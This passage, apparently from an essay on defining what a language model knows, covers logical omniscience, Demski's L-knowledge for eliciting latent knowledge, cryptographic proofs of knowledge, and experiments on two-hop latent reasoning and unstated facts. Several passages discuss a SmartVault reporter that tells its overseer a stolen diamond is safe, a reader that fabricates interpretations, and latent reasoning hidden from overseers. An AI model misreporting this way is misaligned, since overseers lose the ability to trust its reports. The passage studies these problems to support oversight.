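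But the result depends on the wording of the question. Let N be one of these enormous numbers and p one of its factors, and suppose the model's algorithm can also do long division. Given the sentence "p is a factor of N", it divides N by p, finds no remainder and outputs "Yes". The model therefore has algorithmic knowledge that p is a factor of N, though it could never have found p if the question hadn't supplied it. If we instead ask whether N has any factor below some limit a little larger than p, the algorithm may well output "?", even though the answer follows in one step from something the model supposedly knows. Halpern and colleagues accept that algorithmic knowledge need not include its own consequences, but here it also includes the fact that p is a factor of N, which most people would say the model doesn't know.

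Their treatment of encryption raises a different difficulty. Two agents receive the same coded message, but only one has the secret key. Both know the contents implicitly, since the coded text determines them, but only the agent with the key knows them explicitly. This is a sensible conclusion about the encrypted book, but Halpern and colleagues let the key count as part of either the agent's data or its algorithm, depending on the application. They use the division between data and algorithm to separate knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something, so on their account the line between facts and skills depends partly on how someone describes the agent.

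Halpern and colleagues divide time into rounds, and an agent's algorithm must finish within one round. They choose the length of a round for convenience, so anyone who applies their definition to a language model must also decide whether a round is a single forward pass or a page of written reasoning.

### Information available for some purposes

The model in the last example can use the fact that p divides N to check a suggested factor, but not to name one. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, hold that such differences are common in people too. They ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, although they have known how to spell "dreamt" for years. Elga and Rayo suggest that people who solve the puzzle gain access to information they already had, but for a new purpose.

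In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't come up with her name. If we say that Jack believes she lives there, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with a table. Each row gives a situation, such as being asked for a name or an apartment number, and the information available to him in it. A similar table would describe the model that researchers altered to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

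Such a table makes the theory of fragmentation more precise. According to that theory, beliefs are kept separately, which could explain why the model doesn't combine the two facts. If one row holds Anna's workplace, another holds the closure and no row holds both, the model never draws the conclusion. This account doesn't require us to decide how many steps of inference count as obvious. Fagin and Halpern had proposed something similar, a logic in which an agent has several frames of mind and reasons within each one separately.

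Factoring is harder to treat this way because the number alone determines its factors, so there are no two pieces of information to keep apart. If we describe the information in each row using possible worlds, as Elga and Rayo prefer, each row includes everything that follows from its information. Arithmetic is the same in every world, so no row can lack the factors. To avoid this, we have to describe the information more finely, perhaps as separate sentences, and then decide which sentences to put in which row.

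Elga and Rayo define accessible information as information that is immediately available, whether or not the agent had stored it. They borrow a comparison with a bookshop, where a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand. Similarly, a model that works out the factors of 391 fast enough could count as having access to them. This leaves open how fast is fast enough. Definitions with numerical limits on program length and running time are attempts to specify it.

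The rule that a model knows a fact if some prompt gives it access to that fact is too permissive. Elga and Rayo reject the equivalent rule for people because they doubt that any simple principle connects belief to access. They prefer to say that a person believes something if that person's table predicts enough of the behaviour that ordinary people associate with the belief. Factoring gives another reason to reject the rule. For any factor p of a number N, some prompt contains p, and the model would agree that p divides N. The rule therefore implies that a model that can do long division knows every factor of every number it can handle.

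### Choosing the limit

All of these proposals avoid logical omniscience by introducing something that a person has to choose. Fagin and Halpern need an awareness set; Halpern, Moses and Vardi need an algorithm and a length of time to run it; and Elga and Rayo need a list of purposes. Levesque's logic has no such setting, but anyone who chooses it has to accept that the factors of 391 are as inaccessible as those of N.

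Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that, for any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness model of an agent that explicitly knows those sentences and nothing else. An algorithm or a suitable set of impossible worlds can produce the same agent. The awareness version requires an agent that considers no world possible. If the agent has to consider at least one world possible, it can't explicitly know sentences that contradict one another, but the constraints remain weak. The formal definitions therefore fit almost any view of what a model knows. Halpern and Pucella accept that whoever uses one of them must explain where the awareness set or the algorithm comes from.

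Elga and Rayo face the same demand when they divide up purposes. If the table has a row for every possible wording of a question, it only lists what the agent would do, without explaining it. If it has too few rows, it can't capture Jack's trouble with names. They recommend a balance between covering as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible and keeping the description systematic. Two careful people could strike that balance differently, and so disagree about what the same model knows.

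The same problem arises for a neural network, even though its algorithm is already there for anyone to run. If we define what a model knows as whatever it answers "yes" to when asked, the SmartVault system doesn't know about the tampering, because its reporter answers that the diamond is safe. By that definition, the reporter's answer omits nothing the system knows. To count the tampering as known, an overseer has to apply some other procedure to the predictor's internal computation. Enough decoding amounts to working a fact out afresh, so the overseer still has to decide which procedures to allow.

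## Defining knowledge by how cheaply an answer can be computed

An overseer could allow any procedure for reading a model's internal computation, provided the procedure itself uses little enough computation. Demski defined knowledge this way in 2022, as one of three standards for what the SmartVault's predictor knows. The broadest, level 3, counts everything that correlates with the predictor's activity. Level 2 counts only what a slightly altered version of the predictor could report, and level 1 requires the predictor to know that it knows.

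### Everything that correlates with the predictor's activity

Level 3 grew out of *ELK Thought Dump*, where Demski starts from Robert Nozick's theory that knowledge tracks the truth. On this theory, someone who knows that the last domino in a row will fall would not believe it if it were false. Suppose the predictor has seen someone tip the first domino and correctly predicts that the whole row will fall. If we secretly glued the last domino down, the predictor would still predict that it would fall. So if Nozick's condition is about what happens when someone interferes, the predictor doesn't know the last domino will fall. Demski prefers to read the condition as a claim about probability. In the situations the predictor is likely to encounter, the last domino almost always falls when the predictor predicts it will, which is enough for an overseer who relies on the predictor.

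Demski then imagines an observer who has a probability for every way the world might be, including every way the predictor's computation might run. The observer reads the execution trace, which is the complete record of the predictor's computation in one situation, and answers a question X with

P(X | trace),

the probability of X given that record. This works well for the tampered camera. If computations like this one occur almost only when a plan interferes with the camera, the probability of tampering is close to 1, however strangely the predictor encodes it.

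This standard attributes too much knowledge to a model that holds the exact layout of many dominoes but has not worked out how they will fall. The layout determines the outcome, so an observer who reasons perfectly could infer both from the trace. Assuming such an observer brings back the problem of logical omniscience. Demski points out that a reporter built to this standard would know far more than the predictor.

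A correlation can also exist without any thinking. A commenter on *ELK Thought Dump* imagined a memory stick that holds designs for nuclear weapons in a universe without life. In the commenter's view, the stick contains knowledge only in the sense that tree rings do, because it holds information that somebody could turn into knowledge. Level 3 does not distinguish the stick from an engineer who has mastered the designs.

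Building the observer would be difficult too. To interpret a predictor that uses unfamiliar concepts, the observer must already know how those concepts relate to diamonds and cameras, which is the original translation problem. Demski suggests using the probabilities that people would reach if they could think for as long as they liked, but calls this a bit absurd, since it amounts to asking people to study the predictor and see what they can find. It may still be useful as an ideal, because people who had thought the matter through would have no reason to trust a reporter that gave different answers.

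### L-knowledge

Level 2 starts from the idea that people who know something can use it. Demski imagines owning a book about SuperSort, a fictional method that sorts lists faster than any real one. If someone asked for faster code, the owner could look the method up, so in a practical sense the owner knows how to write it. An owner with only an encrypted copy would have to try something else. Demski's informal rule is that you know a fact if a computationally close version of you could report it.

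L-knowledge is Demski's provisional attempt to make this precise. Take a fact X with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and consider programs that read the trace and output two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program can decide X in this situation. If it can, the second bit gives the answer. Let K be the program's length in bits and T the number of steps it takes. The predictor has L-knowledge of X in a situation if some program that is right whenever it answers does answer in that situation, with

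K + log T < L.

The overseer has to choose the limit L. The examples below use logarithms to base 2, so each doubling of the running time adds 1 to the score.

The first bit lets the program decline to answer. Without it, the program would have to be right about the diamond in every situation, including those where the predictor has no information about it. Testing the program on one situation at a time wouldn't avoid this problem, because in each situation either "always yes" or "always no" would pass, as Halpern and colleagues noticed.

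However, as Demski noticed, letting a program decline to answer also makes the definition too easy to meet. A program can check whether the trace comes from one particular situation, give the right answer there, and decline everywhere else. It is never wrong, and it gets the answer without interpreting the trace. Its score depends on how hard the situation is to recognise, which may not be very hard. Suppose a 5,000-bit program reduces every trace to a 64-bit fingerprint and compares it with a stored one. Even among a trillion situations, a second match would be very unlikely. With L set at 6,000, the predictor would count as knowing the answer to almost any yes-or-no question about almost any situation, including how a coin will land in another country.

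We might do better to ask for a program that answers a whole family of questions. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests this approach for people. Most people find it easier to confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 than to factor 1591. Aaronson's explanation is that knowing such answers means knowing how to find them, and someone can have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring.

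The problem is that every question belongs to many families. For example, "Is 432,150 composite?" (whether it is a product of smaller whole numbers) belongs to the family of such questions about large numbers, which are generally hard, and also to the family about numbers that end in 0, which are trivial. In the SmartVault, the family would have to include plans that tamper with the camera. Otherwise, a program that only looked for a diamond in the forecast image would get every answer right.

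L-knowledge also requires a program that makes no errors, so one that is right 95% of the time does not qualify, even though a predictor's information about the room may never be more accurate than that. Demski mentions a looser version that would allow a stated error rate but does not develop it.

### Long programs and long computations

Adding one bit to a program's length raises the score as much as doubling its running time. In an invented example, the predictor holds a very large number, and a 10,000-bit program could factor it in 2^112 steps. The program's score is 10,000 + 112 = 10,112, though a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 160 million years to run it. Suppose also that a translator for the predictor's own concepts, which would reveal the tampering, needs 1,000,000 bits but only 2^30 steps, or about a second at a billion steps a second. Its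 score is 1,000,030.

With L at 20,000, the predictor counts as knowing the factors, even though nobody will ever run this program long enough to get them, but it may not count as knowing about the tampering that its own forecast takes into account. Any limit high enough to include the translator also includes the factoring program. One extra bit of program raises the score as much as doubling the running time, so a long program can score far worse than a short one that runs for much longer. If the score included T itself instead of its logarithm, the factoring program would score about 5 × 10^33 and the translator about 1.07 billion, which would reverse their order.

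To see why the score uses a logarithm, imagine searching for a program by running all of them side by side, giving each a share of computing time that halves with every extra bit of length. Finishing the right program would take roughly 2^K × T steps, and K + log T is the logarithm of that number. (The lowest such score is called Levin complexity.) The score therefore reflects both how hard a program is to find by blind search and how hard it is to run. But machine learning does not search blindly, and training routinely produces networks many thousands of times larger than a million bits (125 kilobytes).

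The same arithmetic undermines Demski's treatment of the encrypted book. If a 256-bit key unlocks the book, building the key into the program makes the program 256 bits longer. If the program instead tries every possible key until readable text appears, its running time grows by a factor of up to 2^256, which also adds 256 to the score. Either way, encryption adds only about 256, plus the length of the decryption routine and perhaps a test for readable text, which is almost nothing compared with a million-bit translator. So a person with an encrypted copy of the SuperSort book, who cannot use it, gets nearly the same score as a person with an ordinary copy.

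Dominoes have an even lower score because a short program can apply the rule by which one domino knocks over the next, and doubling the number of dominoes adds only about 1 to the score. L-knowledge therefore tends to include the cases that level 2 was meant to exclude. Demski accepts this on the grounds that over-counting is safe.

A more serious worry is that L-knowledge might leave out something the predictor really knows, as it does with the million-bit translator whenever L is lower than the translator's score. Demski conjectures that any system that can make plans that importantly rely on X has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L, so facts that matter to its plans wouldn't be left out. A system whose plans relied on concepts that take at least a million bits to translate would be a counterexample for any L below a million.

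### Extracting a secret from a machine

Cryptographers had already needed to define what a machine knows. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) developed a theory of how much knowledge a proof conveys. Displaying a tour through all the points in a network proves that such a tour exists, but it also reveals the tour itself. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

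In a proof of knowledge, one machine, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that it knows a secret, and not merely that the secret exists. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, credit Goldwasser and colleagues with the intuition behind such proofs and define them formally. Under their definition, the prover knows the secret if an efficient program, the extractor, can obtain it by using the prover as a component.

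Let x be the public problem, |x| its length, and p(x) the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. The knowledge error κ(x) is, roughly, the chance that the verifier accepts a prover that doesn't know the secret. Bellare and Goldreich require a single extractor and a constant c such that, whenever p(x) is greater than κ(x), the extractor outputs a solution in an expected number of steps of at most

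|x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)).

If the prover always succeeds and the error is zero, the limit is |x|^c. If the prover succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the extractor may take a thousand times as long. In an equivalent version, the extractor must take a polynomial number of steps on average and succeed with probability at least p(x) − κ(x). It may otherwise report failure, just as Demski's program may give no answer.

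One of their examples uses two networks that have the same pattern of links but different labels on the points. The secret is a relabelling that turns the first network into the second. The prover shuffles the labels of the first network and sends the verifier the result. The verifier then picks one of the two networks at random and asks how to turn it into the shuffled one. A prover that knows the secret can always answer, but one that doesn't can prepare for only one of the questions, so it succeeds half the time and the knowledge error is 1/2. Unlike the verifier, the extractor can return the prover to the moment just after the shuffle and ask the other question. The two answers together give the secret. Repeating the exchange twenty times reduces the error to about one in a million.

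This definition avoids two of the problems with L-knowledge. The same extractor must work for every prover, so nobody can build into it the answer to one situation or the key to one book. The time limit also rules out trying every key when keys are long, because the limit grows only as a power of the problem's length, while the number of possible keys doubles with each extra bit.

However, each consultation with the prover counts as a single step for the extractor, no matter how long the prover takes. Bellare and Goldreich wanted this because it lets them describe what a machine with unlimited computing power knows. *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (Halevi and Micali, 1998) adds the requirement that the time a prover spends on a proof be comparable to the time it would spend extracting the knowledge.

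Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, tied knowledge more closely to how much computation a machine has actually done. Pass summarizes the earlier approach as "A player knows only what he can feasibly compute." Under that rule, a prover that usually takes n steps but occasionally takes n^50 may count as knowing a secret that would take about n^50 steps to compute, even in a conversation where it took only n. Pass instead requires that if a prover takes t steps to convince the verifier in a particular conversation, it could compute the secret in about the same time, perhaps 2t.

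A similar rule for the predictor would have attractive results. If the predictor made a forecast in a billion steps, an overseer could credit it with knowing whatever a general-purpose reader could work out from the trace in two billion more. That knowledge would include the fall of a short row of dominoes, but not the fall of an extremely long row, the factors of a very large number, or the contents of the encrypted book.

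But in the usual cryptographic applications, anyone can check a proposed solution, so it is clear when an extractor has succeeded. Nobody can check a report about the SmartVault's diamond this way. The prover also takes part in an exchange designed to demonstrate its knowledge, while the predictor only forecasts images. Bellare and Goldreich stress that they are defining only the knowledge that the exchange demonstrates.

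### Information that is ready for use

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, uses time as the only test of whether information is explicit. The information must be accessible in constant time, whether or not it can be expressed in words. Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, explains that psychologists usually call knowledge explicit when a person can express it in words, and cites Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can say. By the psychologists' standard, the SmartVault has no explicit knowledge of the tampering, because the tampering never appears in its reporter's output.

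This definition also separates what the model holds about the dominoes from what it would have to work out. The layout is explicit because looking up where one domino stands can take a fixed amount of time. Tracing the fall takes longer the more dominoes there are, so the outcome is not explicit.

An overseer who applied Kirsh's limit to a separate reading program would also have to limit the program's length, because the program might contain a vast table of answers. Aaronson describes a table that lists every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits with a suitable next reply for each. The table is finite, though far too large for the observable universe. A program that looked up its replies there would need none of the reasoning we would normally expect behind them. A penalty on length excludes such programs, and a time limit excludes the factoring program. L-knowledge has both in principle,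 but its time limit is so weak that it hardly matters.

### A decoder that does the work itself

Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall can play chess. In Aaronson's version, the water at Niagara Falls starts in one of many possible states and ends in another. If we label the starting states with chess positions and the final states with good moves, the waterfall turns every position into a good move. The philosophers conclude that a computation's meaning depends entirely on who interprets it.

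Aaronson replies that playing chess this way would require one program to convert a chess position into a state of the water, and another to convert the final state back into a move. Those programs would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves, so they would play just as well without the waterfall.

The program that factors the predictor's number is much like this. It uses the trace only to find out which number to factor, and would work equally well if given the number directly. This suggests we could improve L-knowledge by comparing the least demanding program that reads the trace with the least demanding one that gets only the predictor's input, and crediting the predictor with the difference. If the predictor had already found the factors, reading them from its trace would save an enormous amount of work. For the score to reflect this, though, we would need to weight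 time more heavily than Demski does, because a logarithm reduces 160 million years of computing to 112 points.

Complexity theorists have faced their own version of the decoder that computes the answer itself. To identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, they test whether a program could solve every other such problem with the help of a device that solves the candidate. They restrict the program, often to a very small working memory, because a program allowed polynomial time could ignore the device and solve the other problem alone, and every candidate would pass. Aaronson thinks philosophers who claim that one computation amounts to another should likewise show it with a translation too weak to solve either problem.

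Restricting the reader is harder when the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar. Christiano and colleagues considered a worst case in which the translation is more complex than the predictor itself. A reader too weak to detect tampering on its own might also be too weak to translate what the predictor has worked out, while a stronger one might ignore the predictor's computation and detect the tampering by studying the proposed plan. Christiano responded to Demski by asking which information the predictor uses to improve its forecasts, instead of what a reader could get from the predictor.

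Even if a reader appears to rely on the network, its interpretation may be made up. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in standard logic has an interpretation that makes all of them true. Suppose people provide answers about the vault, and we train a reader to match their words to parts of the predictor's network so that the answers are true. Many matchings may succeed, including one in which "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of eggs.

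More answers would eliminate many of these matchings, but might not eliminate a reader that first predicts what people would say and then constructs an interpretation to fit. This reader would report that the stolen diamond is safe, and could identify numbers in the network that make this answer "true" under its interpretation. We might detect it by substituting the numbers from an unrelated network, since it could construct an equally good interpretation from those. But training might produce a version that works only with the original network.

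Such a reader would not establish L-knowledge, because Demski's definition requires correct answers about the real room. But an overseer can check answers only in scenes people already understand, where the invented interpretation may look as good as a genuine one.

### Programs that nobody has

L-knowledge requires only that a suitable program exists, whether or not anyone has it. Aaronson's discussion of prime numbers shows why this matters. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" also picks out exactly one prime, and it is easy to write a program guaranteed to find it eventually. Still, nobody would say that mathematicians knew this larger prime. According to Aaronson, this is because they had an efficient method for writing out the digits of the smaller prime, but none that they could prove would efficiently produce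 the larger one. If someone proved a certain conjecture about the gaps between primes, the larger prime would count as known too, even though the number and the program for finding it would be the same as before.

Something like this happened in October 2026 with 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Every known algorithm took time that grew exponentially with the number of variables n, so log T grew in proportion to n. The widely used Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no algorithm could do better. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal version of Claude found the core algorithm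 without human input. With Anthropic's algorithm, log T eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows.

The algorithm existed as a mathematical object all along. So a model in 2025 that held a long enough list of conditions already had L-knowledge of whether they could all be satisfied, at a limit where someone who believed the hypothesis would have said it did not. No overseer at the time could have applied the definition correctly. We could count only programs that someone has found, but then the 2025 model would have gained knowledge in October 2026 because someone discovered the algorithm, even though its weights and activations had not changed.

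Halpern and colleagues avoid this by making the algorithm part of the agent. Demski's informal idea for level 2 is that a close version of the model could report the fact, which also seems to require a program related to the model. But the formal definition measures the program's length and running time, not how much of the program the model already contains.

### Knowing that one knows

Level 1 requires the model to know what it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but whose predictions all agree with modern chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer questions as a chemist would, so at level 2 they arguably know the chemistry. They don't know it at level 1, because they don't know they could give those answers.

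Demski takes such a strict standard seriously because deception seems to require knowledge that meets it. To deceive the owner about the diamond, a system would have to know that it could have told the truth. So an overseer who could extract everything at level 1 might be able to prevent deception without solving the harder versions of the problem.

Level 1 might also make the right translator easier to find. L-knowledge limits how much computation a translator can use, but finding one could still take far too long. If the predictor already knew what it knew, some of that search might be unnecessary. However, Demski has no formal definition of level 1, and the SmartVault's predictor may not meet even the informal one. The predictor is trained to forecast camera images accurately, which may require it to take the tampering into account but does not require it to know that it could tell anyone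 about it.

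## Experiments on facts a model stores and facts it must derive

None of these definitions predicts how a real model will handle two facts that it stores but has not joined. A model that stores where Anna works and when the Lyon office will close might give her office's closing date immediately, give it only after writing out its reasoning, or get it wrong. If a model gets it wrong, its weights may lack one of the facts, or it may fail to retrieve a stored fact for this question. It may also be able to retrieve each fact when asked for it alone, yet fail to combine them. Experiments have begun to distinguish these failures.

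### Combining two facts in one forward pass

"When will Anna's office close?" is a two-hop question, because answering it takes one step from Anna to her office in Lyon and another from the Lyon office to its closing date in May. Lyon is the bridge, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers test whether a model can take both steps in a single forward pass by making it answer immediately, without written reasoning.

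A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name often appeared alongside the United States in the training data, the model could guess the answer without retrieving the year. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

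Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They made up 693 couples and gave one partner in each a birthplace. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on the two facts in separate documents, with 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 couples, for whom the training data included only the separate facts.

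The models learned the separate facts, and they could generally name the city if they first wrote down the name of Russ's spouse. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure the probabilities in two of the models, and both gave the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another couple's answer. This is a very clear example of what Audi calls a disposition to believe, because the model can retrieve each fact on request but forms the conclusion only while writing.

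The order in which the model stores the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. A forward pass moves through the layers in one direction, so a model that looks up Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's spouse in a later one finds Hay too late. But if order were the only problem, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training earlier layers on the first facts and later layers on the second, and accuracy stayed near chance. Training the model to represent the bridge partway through the pass didn't help either.

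Llama 3 8B did combine some pairs of facts when both were in the prompt or in the same training document. Success after a shared document is hard to interpret because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, the model can learn to associate Russ and Showing directly if they occur in the same document. It would then have stored the conclusion and would not need to derive it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the failure inside a small network, an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on made-up facts. Some of these facts also appeared as steps in two-hop training examples, while others appeared only alone. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared as a second step in training, even when the first fact had appeared only alone. If the second fact had not appeared as a second step, the network never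 learned to answer, however long it was trained.

By the fifth layer, the network had usually found the bridge. To test whether later layers used it, Zhang and colleagues replaced its activations with those that represented the same bridge in a different fact. Late in training, the network still gave the right answer after this swap. The problem was in the later layers. When a network learns that the Lyon office will close in May, the early layers can find "May", and the later layers only have to pass it to the output. The later layers are therefore not trained to start from "Lyon" and look something up. In line with this explanation, a linear formula could predict the final activations from those in the fifth layer almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

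Zhang and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to train the later layers further on the unpractised facts, presented as activations instead of words. Performance improved substantially, although this training contained no two-hop examples. The second was a looped network, which sends its activations through the same layers twice, so the layers that can look up Lyon's closing date run again after the network has found Lyon. This network answered all the kinds of two-hop question in the test.

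The same failure occurs in ordinary English. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a friend and an enemy. The models could give someone's birthday or employer with about 97% accuracy, but they answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. They then tried nine mixtures of extra training text, most of which linked people to facts about their friends and enemies. The best mixture raised accuracy to 76% for people the text covered. No mixture improved accuracy for people it left out, and accuracy on questions that required combining three facts stayed at about 1% for everyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the text taught the models associations about particular people rather than a reusable way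 of combining facts.

They also suggest that a model must be trained on such text about a person before it can combine facts about them. That may be true of an ordinary transformer trained in the ordinary way, but Zhang and colleagues' remedies overcame a similar limit. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes another remedy, in which training also presents single facts in the position where a second hop normally occurs. Models similar to GPT-2 can then combine facts that were never combined in training.

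These remedies don't add facts. Two networks can learn the same facts but differ in whether they combine them, because of how their layers are arranged or where in a sentence each fact appeared. An overseer with a perfect list of the facts in a model's weights would still not know which conclusions the model could draw without writing anything down.

### Longer chains in newer models

Models trained on ordinary text can have both a two-hop route to an answer and a shortcut. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model could retrieve Texas and then Austin, or go straight from Dallas to Austin. Balesni and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of circuit when they traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A correct answer might then come from both routes at once, which makes it harder to tell whether the model stored the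 answer or derived it.

Newer models combine facts much more often. An example of a two-hop question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 could answer about 10% of such questions, Claude Opus 4 about 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro about 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered about a third of three-hop questions, but every model failed on four-hop questions. Part of this success depended on extra computation, because the Claude and Gemini prompts included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the count, Opus 4 answered 17% of the two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro 46%.

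OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in an informal test by Rohan Subramani, who wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning text for any of the answers. One group of prompts ends with the same steps. The model has to find the inventor after whom a capital city's airport is named, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The prompts differ in how far back they start:

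| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| the Danube, whose farthest-downstream capital the model must find | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, whose longest river the model must find | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| the city where Albert Einstein was born | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, and Astra can presumably state it when asked, but adding that one step cut its accuracy from 62% to 20%. The problem in the longest version therefore seems to be combining the facts rather than finding any one of them. The results come from repeated runs of a few questions, and Subramani allows that Astra may sometimes reach an answer without taking every step. But Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

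Subramani's leading hypothesis is that Astra loops its layers, as Zhang and colleagues' small network did, which would give it several chances to retrieve stored facts. Subramani reports that OpenAI instead credits the gain to a more intelligent model, and objects that such a model would still need some mechanism to carry out the extra steps. In a September 2026 article on looped transformers, Sebastian Raschka still referred to rumours about Astra's architecture.

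Whatever the mechanism, Astra may be able to follow in its activations a chain that Sol can follow only in writing. Whether a fact counts as stored or derivable therefore depends on the model. An overseer who reads only written reasoning would also see less of what Astra, the newer model, has worked out.

### Facts a model holds but does not state

A model can also fail to give a fact that it stores in full. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares how much factual knowledge models encode internally with how much they express in their answers. It calls the difference hidden knowledge, and consistently found some in the models it tested. In the most extreme example, a model had perfect knowledge of an answer by the internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. An overseer who only asked that model the question repeatedly would almost certainly conclude that it did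 not know the answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for unstated facts without examining the models' internals. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without written reasoning. To see whether it could recall the fact outside that context, they asked four ordinary questions. For the Oasis fact, two asked where the band played their first gig, and two asked which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

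Let g(q) be the share of a model's gradable answers to q that are correct, out of eight attempts. Calderon and colleagues count a fact f as encoded if

g(q) > 1/2 for at least one of the two prompts that recreate its original context,

and as known if

g(q) > 1/2 for all four ordinary questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it. In smaller models, missing information was a bigger problem. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion weights, failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. As the Gemma models grew, a larger share of their errors involved facts that they had encoded but could not recall.

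Some of this gap arises because a fact counts as encoded if the model gets at least one answer right, but counts as known only if it gets all four right. A model that can say where Oasis first played, but can't name the band when given the club, counts as not knowing the fact. If one right answer were enough, many such facts would count as known. Calderon and colleagues chose the stricter rule because they think someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is put. Elga and Rayo's approach records separately what information is available for each purpose, so under it the same behaviour would support a different figure.

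The gap varies with how well known a fact is, so it isn't only a matter of definition. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the rare ones. Earlier researchers often took poor performance on rare facts as a sign that models had not stored them, but for the strongest models, most of the difficulty now seems to be in retrieval.

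The questions about Oasis also bear on the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that had learned "A is B" often could not answer "What is B?" Calderon and colleagues still find a weaker version of the effect, but they conclude that models have the association in both directions and have trouble retrieving it in one. Earlier, the effect had looked like a fact missing from the weights in one direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Written reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2, and in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

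The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence than it seems. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model can start from Oasis, retrieve the Boardwalk, and see that it matches the question. This requires the association in only one direction, just as a model can check a suggested factor it could never have found. Written reasoning helps for a similar reason, because a model can list several bands and check each one. So the experiments show that the information is in the weights, but they don't establish that the model stores the reverse fact and fails to find it.

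### Written reasoning as a search of memory

A model that can answer only after writing out its reasoning may not have derived the answer, since the reasoning might instead have helped it recall a stored fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning also helps with facts that need no derivation. They put 2,000 questions, mostly simple ones about single facts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning switched on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated how often at least one of *k* answers would be right.

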